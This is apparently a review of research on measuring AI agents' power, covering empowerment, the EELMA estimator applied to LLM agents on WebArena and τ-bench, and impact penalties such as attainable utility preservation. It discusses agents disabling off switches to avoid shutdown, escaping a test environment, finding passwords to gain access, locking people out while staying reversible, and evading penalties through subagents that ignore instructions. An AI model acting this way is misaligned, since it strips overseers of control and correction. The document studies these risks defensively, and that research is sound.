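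Ji and colleagues argue that the second agent is nevertheless better able to adapt to an unknown reward function, but their comparison depends on drawing rewards with a larger variance when there are more results. If the reward of every result is instead independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the two agents have almost the same expected indirect utility (0.667 for the first and 0.663 for the second). But if the second agent is slightly more reliable and succeeds 85% of the time, empowerment and expected indirect utility rank the agents differently. The second agent's expected indirect utility is then 0.69, which is higher than the first agent's, while its empowerment is only 0.83 bits. So empowerment penalises unreliability more heavily than an agent with an unknown goal would.

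The two measures are still related. Ji and colleagues prove that when there are finitely many states and no state is more likely than another to be rewarding, mutual information sets a minimum for the reward an agent can expect from picking the best of its learned behaviours. The guarantee disappears if the rewards depend mainly on things the agent can't influence, in which case an agent can have any amount of empowerment and gain nothing from it.

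### Where empowerment misjudges power

Turner and colleagues prefer POWER to empowerment, and give three small environments in which they think empowerment goes wrong. In one, empowerment depends on whether we look an odd or an even number of steps ahead. The same happens for an agent that can go from its desk to any of four rooms but then has to come straight back. Its empowerment is 2 bits over one step, 0 over two and 2 again over three, and it keeps alternating as we look further ahead. POWER avoids this by discounting later steps instead of looking at a single step.

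The other two environments have equal empowerment at every horizon, although one of them gives the agent more control. Suppose two agents can each work on a report or on the accounts today, and produce a PDF or a payment tomorrow. The first agent can only finish what it started, so the report leads to the PDF and the accounts lead to the payment. The second agent can produce either result whatever it did today. Each agent can reach two states today and two tomorrow, so each has 1 bit of empowerment over either horizon. But the second agent has four possible futures, while the first has only two.

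Turner and colleagues accept that we could correct this by measuring an agent's influence on the whole sequence of states. The first agent would then have 1 bit and the second 2 bits. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses a measure of this kind and shows that it still has a more basic problem.

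In their example, a person has one of four goals, and a robot decides which controls will work for the next three steps. It can activate a board of seven switches that have nothing to do with any of the goals. The person can then flip one switch or none at each step, which gives eight choices, or 3 bits per step and 9 bits in total. Or it can activate the controls that reach the goals. The person can then reach any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none of them, which makes 13 possible sequences, or log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits. Empowerment therefore ranks the useless switches far above the controls that reach the goals.

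Ji and colleagues show that when states are continuous, an agent can have infinite empowerment even if all the states it can reach lie within a tiny region, and so have almost the same reward under any reward function that changes smoothly. A robot arm that could stop with perfect precision at any point within a millimetre, for example, would have infinite empowerment.

### Estimating empowerment from text

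For a small environment with known rules, we can compute empowerment with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which repeatedly adjusts the frequencies of the actions until the mutual information stops rising. This isn't possible for an agent that browses websites, because we can't list all the pages it could see or all the text it could type.

In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) estimate empowerment, a related quantity, from records of what agents do. They want a way to evaluate agents without writing goals and scoring rules by hand, and they hypothesize that empowerment correlates with general capability.

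They estimate effective empowerment, which is the mutual information between the actions an agent takes and later states, averaged over the states it visits. Ji and colleagues distinguish this from potential empowerment, the maximum described so far. They compare potential empowerment to standing on a mountain peak from which many trails lead down, and effective empowerment to going down different trails.

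Song and colleagues call their method EELMA. It works in four steps:

1. Record many runs. From each, take an observation, the agent's next action, and an observation from a random later time.
2. Use a language model to convert each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. This matters because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same state.
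3. Train neural networks to pick out the real later observation from a batch of others, once using only the current observation and once also using the action.
4. Subtract the first score from the second. If knowing the action makes the real future easier to recognise, the action probably influenced it.

The average difference between the two scores is the estimate of effective empowerment. Both scores come from objectives that give lower bounds on mutual information, but the difference between two lower bounds can be too high or too low. Some of the estimates are negative, although mutual information cannot be.

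Song and colleagues first tested the method on text versions of two games. In one, an agent moves around a five-by-five grid containing boxes. In the other, the Tower of Hanoi, it moves four disks between three rods without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. These games have few states, so the researchers could calculate effective empowerment directly by counting what followed each action. For individual states, the rank correlation between EELMA's estimates and the directly calculated values was between 0.80 and 0.94, where 1 would mean exactly the same order.

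The estimates also make sense. An agent enclosed by immovable boxes has very little effective empowerment. It has more if there is a way out, and more still if it can push the boxes. In the Tower of Hanoi, an agent has more effective empowerment when the disks are spread across the rods than when they are all on one.

EELMA's advantage over direct counting appears when different texts describe the same state. On the grid, after another language model reworded the observations, direct counting had a typical error of 0.30 bits, while EELMA's was 0.05. The results for the reworded Tower of Hanoi are inconsistent. Song and colleagues report a typical error of only 0.13 bits for EELMA, but an appendix shows its average estimate falling to 0.03 bits when the true average is about 0.30.

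In both games, changes that made an agent better at reaching its goals generally also raised its effective empowerment:

- **Reasoning:** without an instruction to reason step by step, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the Tower of Hanoi.
- **Memory:** letting the agent see its last three responses raised it from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits in the Tower of Hanoi.
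- **Model:** proprietary models generally scored higher than open-weight ones. Larger Qwen2.5 models scored higher than smaller ones, but size made no clear difference for Gemma 3 or Llama 3.2.

Adding boxes or disks lowered the agents' effective empowerment relative to the maximum possible. A language model's estimates of empowerment, based on a written definition and a summary of the data, were 10 to 25 times too high.

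### Websites and customer service

Song and colleagues then applied EELMA to WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on copies of real websites. They compared four models on a software-development site, a copy of Reddit, an online shop and the shop's administration pages. On three of the sites, effective empowerment rose with the agents' average discounted reward, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The online shop showed no clear relationship, perhaps because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on reaching the right page. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39.

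Discounted reward favours agents that finish quickly. The picture is different if we add up the tasks that three of the models completed and average their empowerment over the four sites:

| Model | Tasks completed, out of 655 | Average effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 71 | 0.42 bits |
| GPT-4o | 92 | 0.59 bits |
| o3 | 99 | 0.42 bits |

OpenAI's o3 completed the most tasks, but its effective empowerment was no higher than that of GPT-4o-mini, which completed the fewest. o3 also took more steps than GPT-4o on most of the sites. These are old models with low success rates, so stronger agents might show a different pattern.

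The fourth model, Qwen2.5-32B, performed badly on the Reddit tasks but had surprisingly high effective empowerment. In 43 of its 106 runs, it left the copy of Reddit and went to outside websites, including the real Reddit. Song and colleagues say this artificially inflated the estimate. It did make the estimate a worse guide to task performance, but an agent that can leave its test environment has more power, and an administrator would want a measure of power to show that.

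The other benchmark was τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents that act by calling tools. On airline tasks, three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters had estimated empowerment of 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits, in the same order as their performance. On retail tasks the order reversed. All three models failed at least 93% of these tasks, and the smaller ones made up many invalid tool calls, which produced a variety of error messages. EELMA counted this as influence because different calls did lead to different messages, though the models were affecting only the wording of the errors.

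In a final experiment, Song and colleagues stopped logging agents in to the shop's administration pages automatically, so an agent had to find a username and password on another page and enter them to do its tasks. GPT-4o managed this in 137 of 182 runs when it could remember its previous step. Entering valid login details scored an average of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames. EELMA therefore detected an important gain in access without a reward for logging in or instructions to look for it.

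### Options held and options exercised

EELMA could find the logins because some agents logged in. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o without memory never did, although both had access to the page with the password. A record of their behaviour would not show that logging in was an option.

*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) emphasises that the original measure concerns only potential influence, so an agent can have empowerment without ever acting on it. Effective empowerment instead measures the options an agent exercises, so it misses any that the agent has but never uses. If an agent always takes the same action in a given state, we learn nothing new about the future from knowing the action, and its effective empowerment there is 0.

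Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that this is how a rational agent with a single goal tends to behave, because it has no reason to choose at random once it has found the best action. For such agents, all the mutual information between actions and results comes from differences between goals. With N equally likely goals, the mutual information can't exceed log₂ N bits, however many options the agent has.

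The goals that researchers set during data collection therefore strongly affect EELMA's estimates. Song and colleagues gave their agents many different goals. The goals are not an input to the estimator, but they make the agents act differently in the same state, and EELMA largely measures this variation.

Suppose the office agent can produce any of its four results (the three report formats and the payment), each with certainty. Its potential empowerment is always 2 bits, but its effective empowerment depends on what we ask for and how it responds:

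| Behaviour during data collection | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|
| Always files a PDF | 0 bits |
| Files a PDF in 98% of runs and sends a payment in 2% | 0.14 bits |
| Is asked for each result equally often, and complies | 2 bits |
| Gets the same requests, but does nothing when asked to pay | 2 bits |
| Gets the same requests, but files a PDF when asked to pay | 1.5 bits |
| Picks one of the four results at random | 2 bits |

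In the first row, the agent scores the same as one with no access to the account. A developer who monitored only effective empowerment could conclude that the agent was harmless.

An agent that refuses to pay can score as high as one that pays, because "nothing happened" also counts as a distinct result. So a high score doesn't show that the agent is willing to use its most dangerous option. A high score isn't evidence of competence either. As the last row shows, acting at random can produce as much mutual information as following four different instructions perfectly.

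The exact value of effective empowerment can never exceed the potential empowerment of the same actions over the same period. A high exact value would therefore prove that an agent has options, but an agent with a low one could still have any number of options it doesn't use. This may not matter much when evaluating capability, because a skill that never appears under many varied goals is probably missing or weak, but unused options may be the main concern when evaluating power.

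Testers can narrow the gap by asking an agent to use the worrying options in a safe copy of the environment. If the agent refuses, they still have to find out whether it is unable or only unwilling.

### Tools as a menu

Developers could avoid the problem of unused options by listing an agent's tools and permissions directly. Counting the items may seem a natural way to measure what the agent can do.

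*The Menu Is an Execution Prior* (Yan, Lin and Wang, 2026) provides good evidence that the number of tools is a poor guide to ability. The researchers tested one model on 304 tasks from ToolBench, a benchmark with more than 16,000 software tools. For each task, the model could make up to eight calls and could use only the 32 tools on a list prepared in advance. It solved 224 tasks with the benchmark's official lists and 273 with lists selected by the researchers' method. It solved 50 tasks only with the new lists and one only with the official lists.

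The official lists contain the tools whose descriptions best match the request. Yan and colleagues build their lists by looking for a complete chain of tools. To email a customer a receipt, for example, an agent may first need to look up the order, create the receipt and find the customer's address. A list with ten ways of sending email but no way to find the address is useless for this task. The new lists contained a complete chain for 70% of tasks, and the official ones for 51%. Even official lists of 128 tools contained one for only 69%. The researchers did not report how many tasks the model could solve with those longer lists.

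Tools are therefore often complements, meaning each is worth more when the others are available. The tool that sends email adds nothing to the receipt task unless the agent can also find the address. Neither the counting rule nor Nehring and Puppe's diversity measure can represent this, because under both, an option never adds more to a menu than to a smaller menu contained in it.

The order of the tools also matters. Listing the same official tools in a better order raised the success rate from 74% to 77%. A menu in the formal sense has no order, so both lists offer the same options, and the improvement must come from the model's ability to find and use them.

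The study measures success at requested tasks, which is only part of what tools make possible. Its success rates also depend on which model grades the results. On 50 difficult tasks, the new lists had success rates of 70% and 72% when graded by two older models, but 34% when graded by GPT-5.5. The new lists ranked first under all three graders, though under GPT-5.5 they led the best alternative by only four percentage points.

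Complete chains can also be dangerous. A lookup tool that looks harmless could complete a chain that ends in a payment. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method could make harmful chains easier to carry out.

### What an evaluation of power has to fix

Two evaluators could study the same agent, make no calculation errors, and still reach opposite conclusions about its power. To make their results comparable, they would have to specify at least four things.

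The evaluator has to decide which results count as different. In the retail tasks, treating each error message as a separate result made the weakest model look the most powerful. Grouping all failed calls together would probably have removed much of that effect.

Empowerment depends on the time horizon, since an agent may have little influence over the next minute but a great deal over the next month. Ji and colleagues computed empowerment in a grid of two rooms joined by a narrow door. When they gave little weight to later steps, both the door and the centres of the rooms had high empowerment. With a longer horizon, the highest values were around the door, from which the agent could enter either room. Similarly, a short test could miss the importance of a password that becomes useful only several steps later.

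An evaluator has to decide whether to measure what an agent can do, what a more skilled agent could do with the same access, or both. In the login experiment, GPT-4o could log in but GPT-4o-mini could not. GPT-4o-mini's failure is relevant to deciding whether to deploy that model today, but it doesn't show that the password is safe where it is, because the next model might find it. Evaluators can separate skill from access by testing several models with the same permissions, and then one model with several sets of permissions.

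**Access.** The evaluator has to list the tools, accounts and information that the agent can reach, including those that nobody meant to provide. The Qwen model's visits to the real Reddit show that the intended boundary of a test can differ from the actual one. Access also includes people and other programs that will act on the agent's requests. Song and colleagues say that empowerment, as they use it, doesn't capture indirect influence over what others believe and do. For example, an agent that can persuade a finance officer to make a payment may have much more power than its own tools give it.

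An evaluator who bases the estimate on behaviour also has to report which goals the agent received and how often it refused. Most of the cost comes from collecting the data. On WebArena, training the estimator added about 5% to the cost of running the agents, and the estimates were stable with about half of the recorded runs.

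## Penalties for changing what can be reached or achieved

Evaluations measure the power an agent already has. Developers can also use a measure of options to influence what an agent does by subtracting an impact penalty from its reward when it changes what can be reached or achieved.

The aim is to prevent side effects. It is easy to reward an agent for carrying a box across a room, but hard to list everything it shouldn't break on the way. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this reward at each step:

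total reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

The baseline is the state with which we compare the current state. The function d measures how much the two differ, and β sets the weight of the penalty. If d depends on what the agent can reach from each state, the penalty compares the agent's menu after the action with its menu under the baseline.

A penalty is more flexible than a ban. An agent that breaks a vase by taking a shortcut saves only a little time, so a modest penalty makes the longer route better. An agent that has to make an omelette can still break eggs, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty.

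The simplest penalty depends on how hard it is to return to the baseline state. Any irreversible action makes returning impossible, so the agent receives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. After one irreversible action, such as cracking an egg, the penalty gives the agent no further reason to avoid more serious damage, such as setting the kitchen on fire.

### What to compare with

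There are three common baselines:

- **Starting state:** the world as it was when the agent began.
- **Inaction:** the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since it began.
- **Stepwise inaction:** the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, introduced this baseline.

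The starting state baseline can cause interference, because it penalizes the agent for changes that others make. In one test environment, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer. Nobody can bring the sushi back once the customer has eaten it, so the agent has a reason to take it off the belt first. Similarly, an office agent could have a reason to stop a colleague from deleting an old draft.

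The inaction baseline avoids this, because the customer also eats the sushi if the agent does nothing. But it can cause offsetting, where the agent undoes the results of its own task. Suppose the agent gets a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. In the baseline the vase breaks, so the agent keeps getting a penalty for as long as the vase is intact. Its best plan may be to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

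With stepwise inaction, the agent is penalized for each effect only once, so it gains nothing by putting the vase back. But this baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing in the last step, so the baseline includes the broken vase. Turner and colleagues therefore use a model to simulate several more steps of inaction from both the actual state and the baseline state, and compare the results.

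Even with these simulations, the agent may have no reason to prevent damage it has already been penalized for. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives a penalty when it opens the door, because the simulation predicts that the vase will break. After that, the baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door.

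They recommend going back to the inaction baseline, which gives the agent a reason to close the door. To prevent harmful offsetting, they would reward the agent for every state in which the rescued vase is intact, not just for rescuing it. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, raise three objections. A reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also outweigh other side effects. Many tasks have no final state to reward. An agent that keeps earning rewards after it has finished has a reason to avoid shutdown. They suggest using a causal model to separate the consequences of completing the task, which the agent should leave alone, from the effects of the steps along the way, which it may undo.

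Both inaction baselines also assume that doing nothing is a sensible default. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. The agent would therefore receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would also spill in the crash.

### Three formulas

Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed, starts with how easily the agent can get from one state to another. The reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x is the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy achieves, where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get there. With γ = 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.729, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. If s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state and there are |S| states in total, the penalty is

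d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × the sum, over all states y, of max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0).

The agent pays for every state that has become harder to reach, but gets no credit for states that have become easier to reach.

Attainable utility preservation replaces target states with a set of auxiliary reward functions, which have nothing to do with the agent's task. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the attainable utility for auxiliary reward i if the agent takes action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The agent's reward becomes

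R(s, a) − λ × [the sum of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|] / [the sum of Qᵢ(s, ∅)],

where both sums are over all auxiliary rewards and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Because of the absolute value, the agent pays for gains as well as losses.

Side effects matter because we may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. The future-tasks method therefore gives the agent an extra reward, while it works on its current task, for being able to complete possible future tasks. Each future task is to reach one particular state, and all states have equal weight. Suppose the agent would need n steps to reach a state from its current state, and n′ steps from the baseline state. In a deterministic world, the extra reward for that state is proportional to the smaller of γⁿ and γⁿ′, so the agent can't earn more by making the task easier than it would be from the baseline. The smaller value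 falls short of γⁿ′ by max(γⁿ′ − γⁿ, 0), which is that state's term in the relative reachability penalty. The two methods therefore give the agent the same incentives in a deterministic world.

Each formula relies on a way of ranking menus. If every state is either reachable or not, relative reachability counts the states in the baseline menu that are missing from the new menu. The penalty is therefore zero exactly when the new menu contains everything in the baseline menu, which is also when set inclusion ranks the new menu as at least as good. Every lost state has the same weight, which is a form of anonymity.

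In attainable utility preservation, the auxiliary rewards act as possible preferences. The method penalizes the agent for gains as well as losses, so the penalty is zero only if the new menu and the baseline menu are equally good under every auxiliary reward. This condition is stricter than comparing expected indirect utility, where a gain for one preference can make up for a loss for another. If the method penalized only losses, the penalty would be zero exactly when Foster's effective freedom ranks the new menu at least as high as the baseline menu.

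### An example with 13 states

Suppose there are 13 states, and the office agent can reach six of them if it does nothing. If it instead deletes the only copies of two old reports to make room for a payment program, it loses the two states in which it delivers one of those reports and gains three in which it pays one of three suppliers. It can then reach seven states.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
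|---|---|---|
| Change in the number of states | 7 − 6 | +1 |
| Change in empowerment | log₂ 7 − log₂ 6 | +0.22 bits |
| Relative reachability | 2/13 | 0.15 |
| Equally weighted absolute difference | (2 + 3)/13 | 0.38 |

A penalty for reducing the number of options would be zero here, because the number rises. A penalty for reducing empowerment would also be zero. Krakovna and colleagues make this point with the conveyor belt. If an agent broke a vase but saved the sushi, its empowerment could stay the same, so it would receive no penalty for breaking the vase.

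The absolute difference in the table is divided by the total number of states. Turner and colleagues' formula divides by attainable utility under inaction instead, which gives 5/6 if there is one auxiliary reward for each state, worth 1 if the agent can reach that state and 0 otherwise. The same change therefore brings a larger penalty when the agent has fewer options. Losing all six states would bring a penalty of 6/6 = 1, multiplied by λ. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, finishing the task earned a reward of 1 but also ended the episode, which reduced all auxiliary rewards to zero. The agent never finished when λ was above 1, because the penalty was then larger than the reward.

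### Why charge for gains?

If agents are penalized only for losses, they can gain power without penalty. In the example, the office agent's penalty would still be 2/13 if it became able to reach all seven states it couldn't reach before.

Turner and colleagues were mainly concerned about shutdown. Suppose an agent predicts that its developers will switch it off unless it disables the off switch. Disabling the switch raises its attainable utility for almost every auxiliary reward, because an agent that is off can't achieve anything. A penalty discourages this only if it applies to gains in attainable utility as well as losses.

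This works only if the comparison extends far enough into the future. If the agent can still disable the switch in the next step, waiting one step hardly changes what it can achieve. With an auxiliary reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on and γ = 0.996, the penalty for disabling the switch now would be at most 1. The penalty would be 250 if the agent compared staying on with being off.

The disadvantage is that the penalty also applies to gains, many of which are useful. If someone else has deleted two reports, the office agent receives a penalty of 2/13 for restoring them, the same as for deleting them. It also receives a penalty for looking up a client's address if that lets it send a report that it couldn't send before. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that discovers a free way to capture carbon dioxide while doing its job. The agent should use the discovery,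 but the penalty discourages it from doing so.

The argument from uncertain preferences doesn't support penalising an agent for gaining options. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* describes side effects as a problem that arises when an AI system has to act before a person reveals the true objective. The system should then maximise its expected performance over the plausible objectives. This is a good reason to keep options open, but new options can only improve expected performance. Penalising them makes sense only if we want to limit the agent's power even when that makes it less useful.

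### Experiments in small worlds

Researchers first tested these penalties on grids with a few dozen states. Krakovna and colleagues trained agents on the sushi and vase tasks and on a third task, in which the agent must push a box out of its way. If the agent takes the shortest route, it pushes the box into a corner and can't get it out, but a slightly longer route leaves the box movable. The researchers ran each combination of penalty and baseline 20 times.

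With relative reachability and the starting state baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt. With discounted relative reachability and the inaction baseline, it rescued the vase and then put it back. With stepwise inaction, it behaved well in all three tasks. When the agent was given the simpler penalty for being unable to return to the baseline, it failed the box task with every baseline, because both ways of moving the box were irreversible.

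For each penalty, the researchers chose the weight β that did best on a score that included the side effects. The agent never saw this score, but a developer normally wouldn't have one to choose β with, because the penalty is supposed to cover side effects nobody anticipated.

Turner and colleagues used five grids, in which the agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner (Options), bumping into a person (Damage), disabling an off switch (Correction), putting a rescued vase back on its belt (Offset) and blocking a pallet on its way to a person (Interference). They generated 30 auxiliary rewards at random. Most of the agents could simulate nine steps ahead with a perfect model.

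| Agent | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| Attainable utility preservation | None |
| Same, but charging only for losses | Correction |
| Same, but with the inaction baseline | Offset |
| Same, but with the starting state baseline | Correction, Interference |
| Relative reachability with the inaction baseline | Correction, Offset |
| No penalty | Options, Damage, Correction |

The results support the choice of baseline and the decision to penalize gains more than they support using auxiliary rewards instead of target states. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used the same baseline and also penalized gains. The results also depend on details of the set-up. In Krakovna and colleagues' version of the off-switch test, agents with the starting state baseline left the switch alone.

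Surprisingly, random auxiliary rewards worked, and five were enough in the Options grid. Turner and colleagues attribute this to the way attainable utilities for different goals rise and fall together. Spilled paint makes it harder to achieve any goal that requires a clean floor, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue a few random goals will often preserve its ability to pursue the right one.

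The experiments on future tasks added puzzles in which the agent collects coins and can get boxes stuck. Without a penalty, the agent caused an average of two side effects per episode in a puzzle with two boxes and three in a puzzle with three. An exact version of the method reduced this to zero in the smaller puzzle but ran out of memory in the larger one. With a neural network that estimated the same reward, the agent averaged 0.53 side effects in the smaller puzzle and 1.04 in the larger one. In the sushi restaurant, the exact version interfered in every episode without a baseline but in none with one.

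### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a more demanding test, a benchmark based on Conway's Game of Life. In this game, cells on a grid come to life or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive, and a small disturbance can spread far. The benchmark's first agents performed their tasks well but caused large side effects.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife, which has billions of possible states, using a single auxiliary reward. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning how much of this reward it could attain from different states, before training on its real task with the penalty.

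The researchers measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed patterns of green cells, which had no effect on its task reward. The table compares the agent with one trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
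| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

A simpler penalty, for every cell that differed from its starting state, reduced side effects even more in two of the tasks where nothing changed by itself, but agents with this penalty earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, these agents usually earned nothing. Attainable utility preservation is more selective because it penalizes changes that are easy to undo only lightly. If the agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, its attainable utility for any reward between 0 and 1 differs by at most 1 between them. With the discount rate in these experiments, the largest possible difference between any two states was about 33.

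With a single auxiliary reward, the penalty compares menus by their indirect utility for one arbitrary preference, so losing options that don't affect that utility incurs no penalty. The method's success here depends on attainable utilities being correlated, as they seem to be in SafeLife. But Turner and colleagues could not explain why four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than one, when more had helped in the small grids. They also tested the agents in the same environments they had trained them in.

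The agent also became more cautious when the final value of λ, the penalty's weight, rose from 0.1 to 0.5, and at higher values it stopped moving entirely. Developers could choose the weight by starting high and lowering it until the agent does something useful, but Lindner and colleagues warn that the range of good values may be narrow, so one reduction could take the agent from doing nothing to causing harm. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add that developers may not notice they have lowered the weight too far if the agent can foresee long-term effects that they can't.

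### Language-model agents

There has been little work on applying these penalties to language-model agents. One obstacle is that nobody can list all the states such an agent could reach or calculate its attainable utility for a random goal.

The closest attempt is *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), which keeps the form of attainable utility preservation but replaces attainable utilities with scores from other models, called overseers. The penalty for an action is the difference between an overseer's score for that action and its score for a cautious baseline action, summed over all overseers.

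The method also adjusts the weight λ automatically. After each step, λ changes by η × (loss − α), where α is the rate of violations the developer will accept and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.1, a violation with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09, and a step without a violation lowers it by 0.01. Nine safe steps therefore offset one violation, which keeps the long-run rate of violations at about 10%.

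Overman and Bayati tested the method on text adventure games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, in which players can gain points by lying, stealing or hurting others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the available actions, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 judged matters such as honesty and fairness. The baseline was the action with the fewest violations. The results for one game are averages over ten runs of 100 steps:

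| Setting | Violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |

The rewards varied a lot between runs, so the small increase in the second row is probably due to chance. In a coding test, the method also reduced harmful results but solved fewer tasks.

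This is good evidence that weaker models can restrain a stronger one, but it has little bearing on how to rank menus. The overseers score actions directly, so the penalty doesn't have to measure what the agent could do afterwards. The method also learns from violations that have already happened, and Overman and Bayati say it is less suitable for very rare catastrophes.

Other recent work penalises specific harms. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies language-model agents whose favours to each other sometimes harm an absent team. Penalising this harm reduced how often it occurred from 43.9% to 24.1% of the favours designed as traps. The share of favours granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the agents asking for help fell by the same amount.

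In practice, developers rely more on labels and filters. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a common standard for connecting tools to agents that lets providers label their tools as read-only or destructive, though the labels are only advisory. It also mentions a guard that blocks hard-to-reverse actions. Like the earliest penalties, a simple rule against irreversible actions would treat sending one email the same as erasing a database.

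### Which states and rewards to include

In the 13-state example, the penalty for the same behavior depends on how finely we divide the states. If we divide each of the two lost states into ten, perhaps by distinguishing different wordings of the reports, there are 31 states and relative reachability rises from 2/13 to 20/31, or about 0.65. If we instead divide each of the other 11 states into ten, it falls to 2/112, or about 0.02.

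Equal weights can also favour the wrong action. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for each kilogram of waste. It would choose a process that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases a lot of harmless oxygen. Making the whole penalty larger or smaller doesn't fix this, because a kilogram of either still adds the same amount to the penalty.

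A very detailed description of the world makes every action look important. An agent's slightest movement can eventually change the weather, so an agent that predicts such effects might be penalized heavily for anything it does. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of later states rather than comparing two exact histories. Random influences would then largely cancel out, but this doesn't settle which differences matter.

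Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning a weight for each state from human feedback. This brings people's values back into the penalty, which seems to defeat its purpose, since it was meant to work without specifying those values. Naiff and Goel reply that it is easier to learn what counts as a large impact than to learn everything people value. People who disagree about whether an event is good may still agree that it is important. Overestimating an impact is also relatively harmless, since it only makes the agent more cautious than it needs to be.

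The random auxiliary rewards suggest that precise weights aren't always necessary. But the evidence comes from gridworlds and SafeLife, where a stuck box or a destroyed pattern makes many goals harder to achieve. A leak of confidential files, however, might not change what the agent itself can achieve.

### Options that matter to other people

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation measure the agent's options, and an agent can keep all of its own options while taking away other people's. Suppose the office agent locks every employee out of the company's files but could let them back in with a single command. The agent can still reach every state, including those where employees have access, so the penalty is almost zero. A more capable agent can make more changes while keeping the ability to reverse them.

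The same problem affects a more recent definition of side effects. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on pricing the risks of AI agents, treats an action as having no side effects if the agent alone can freely and instantly reverse it. By that definition, locking out the employees has no side effects, even if the agent never lets them back in.

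Defenders of attainable utility preservation can reply that its purpose is to keep mistakes correctable. If the agent could still restore access, its developers can give it a better objective that makes it do so. This defence is reasonable only if the developers remain in control and are not themselves locked out. Penalising gains helps only if the agent had to acquire new powers to lock the files. A more direct solution is to measure people's own options.

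### Power held through a second agent

An agent may be able to avoid a penalty on gains by giving power to a second agent. Stuart Armstrong set out this objection in full in his 2020 post *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*.

Suppose the office agent could finish its reports faster if it could pay suppliers. Instead of getting access to payments itself, it starts another program that ignores all instructions and makes any payment that would speed up the reports. The agent is then no better able to achieve most auxiliary goals, such as getting one particular supplier paid, so its penalty may be small. With the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent also receives no penalty for what the program does later, because the program would do it even if the agent did nothing.

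Naiff and Goel explain that this works only if the first agent doesn't control the second, since the second agent's actions would otherwise count as the first agent's own. Creating the second agent also must not incur a large penalty. They think these conditions are easy to meet, and point out that the first agent could persuade a person to help instead.

Penalties on losses are less vulnerable to subagents. *Subagents and impact measures* says in a summary of the results that a second agent can make the first stronger than the penalty would allow, but not weaker. Starting another program doesn't let the office agent avoid the penalty for the two reports it deleted. But a penalty on losses doesn't limit the agent's power, even without a second agent.

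One possible reply is to use the agent's main reward as the auxiliary reward. The second program is useful to the office agent only if it raises the agent's expected main reward, and that increase would then count as a gain. This requires a simulation that runs long enough to predict the increase. Using the main reward also increases the penalty on ordinary work, because the agent would be penalized for anything that improved its chances of finishing a report.

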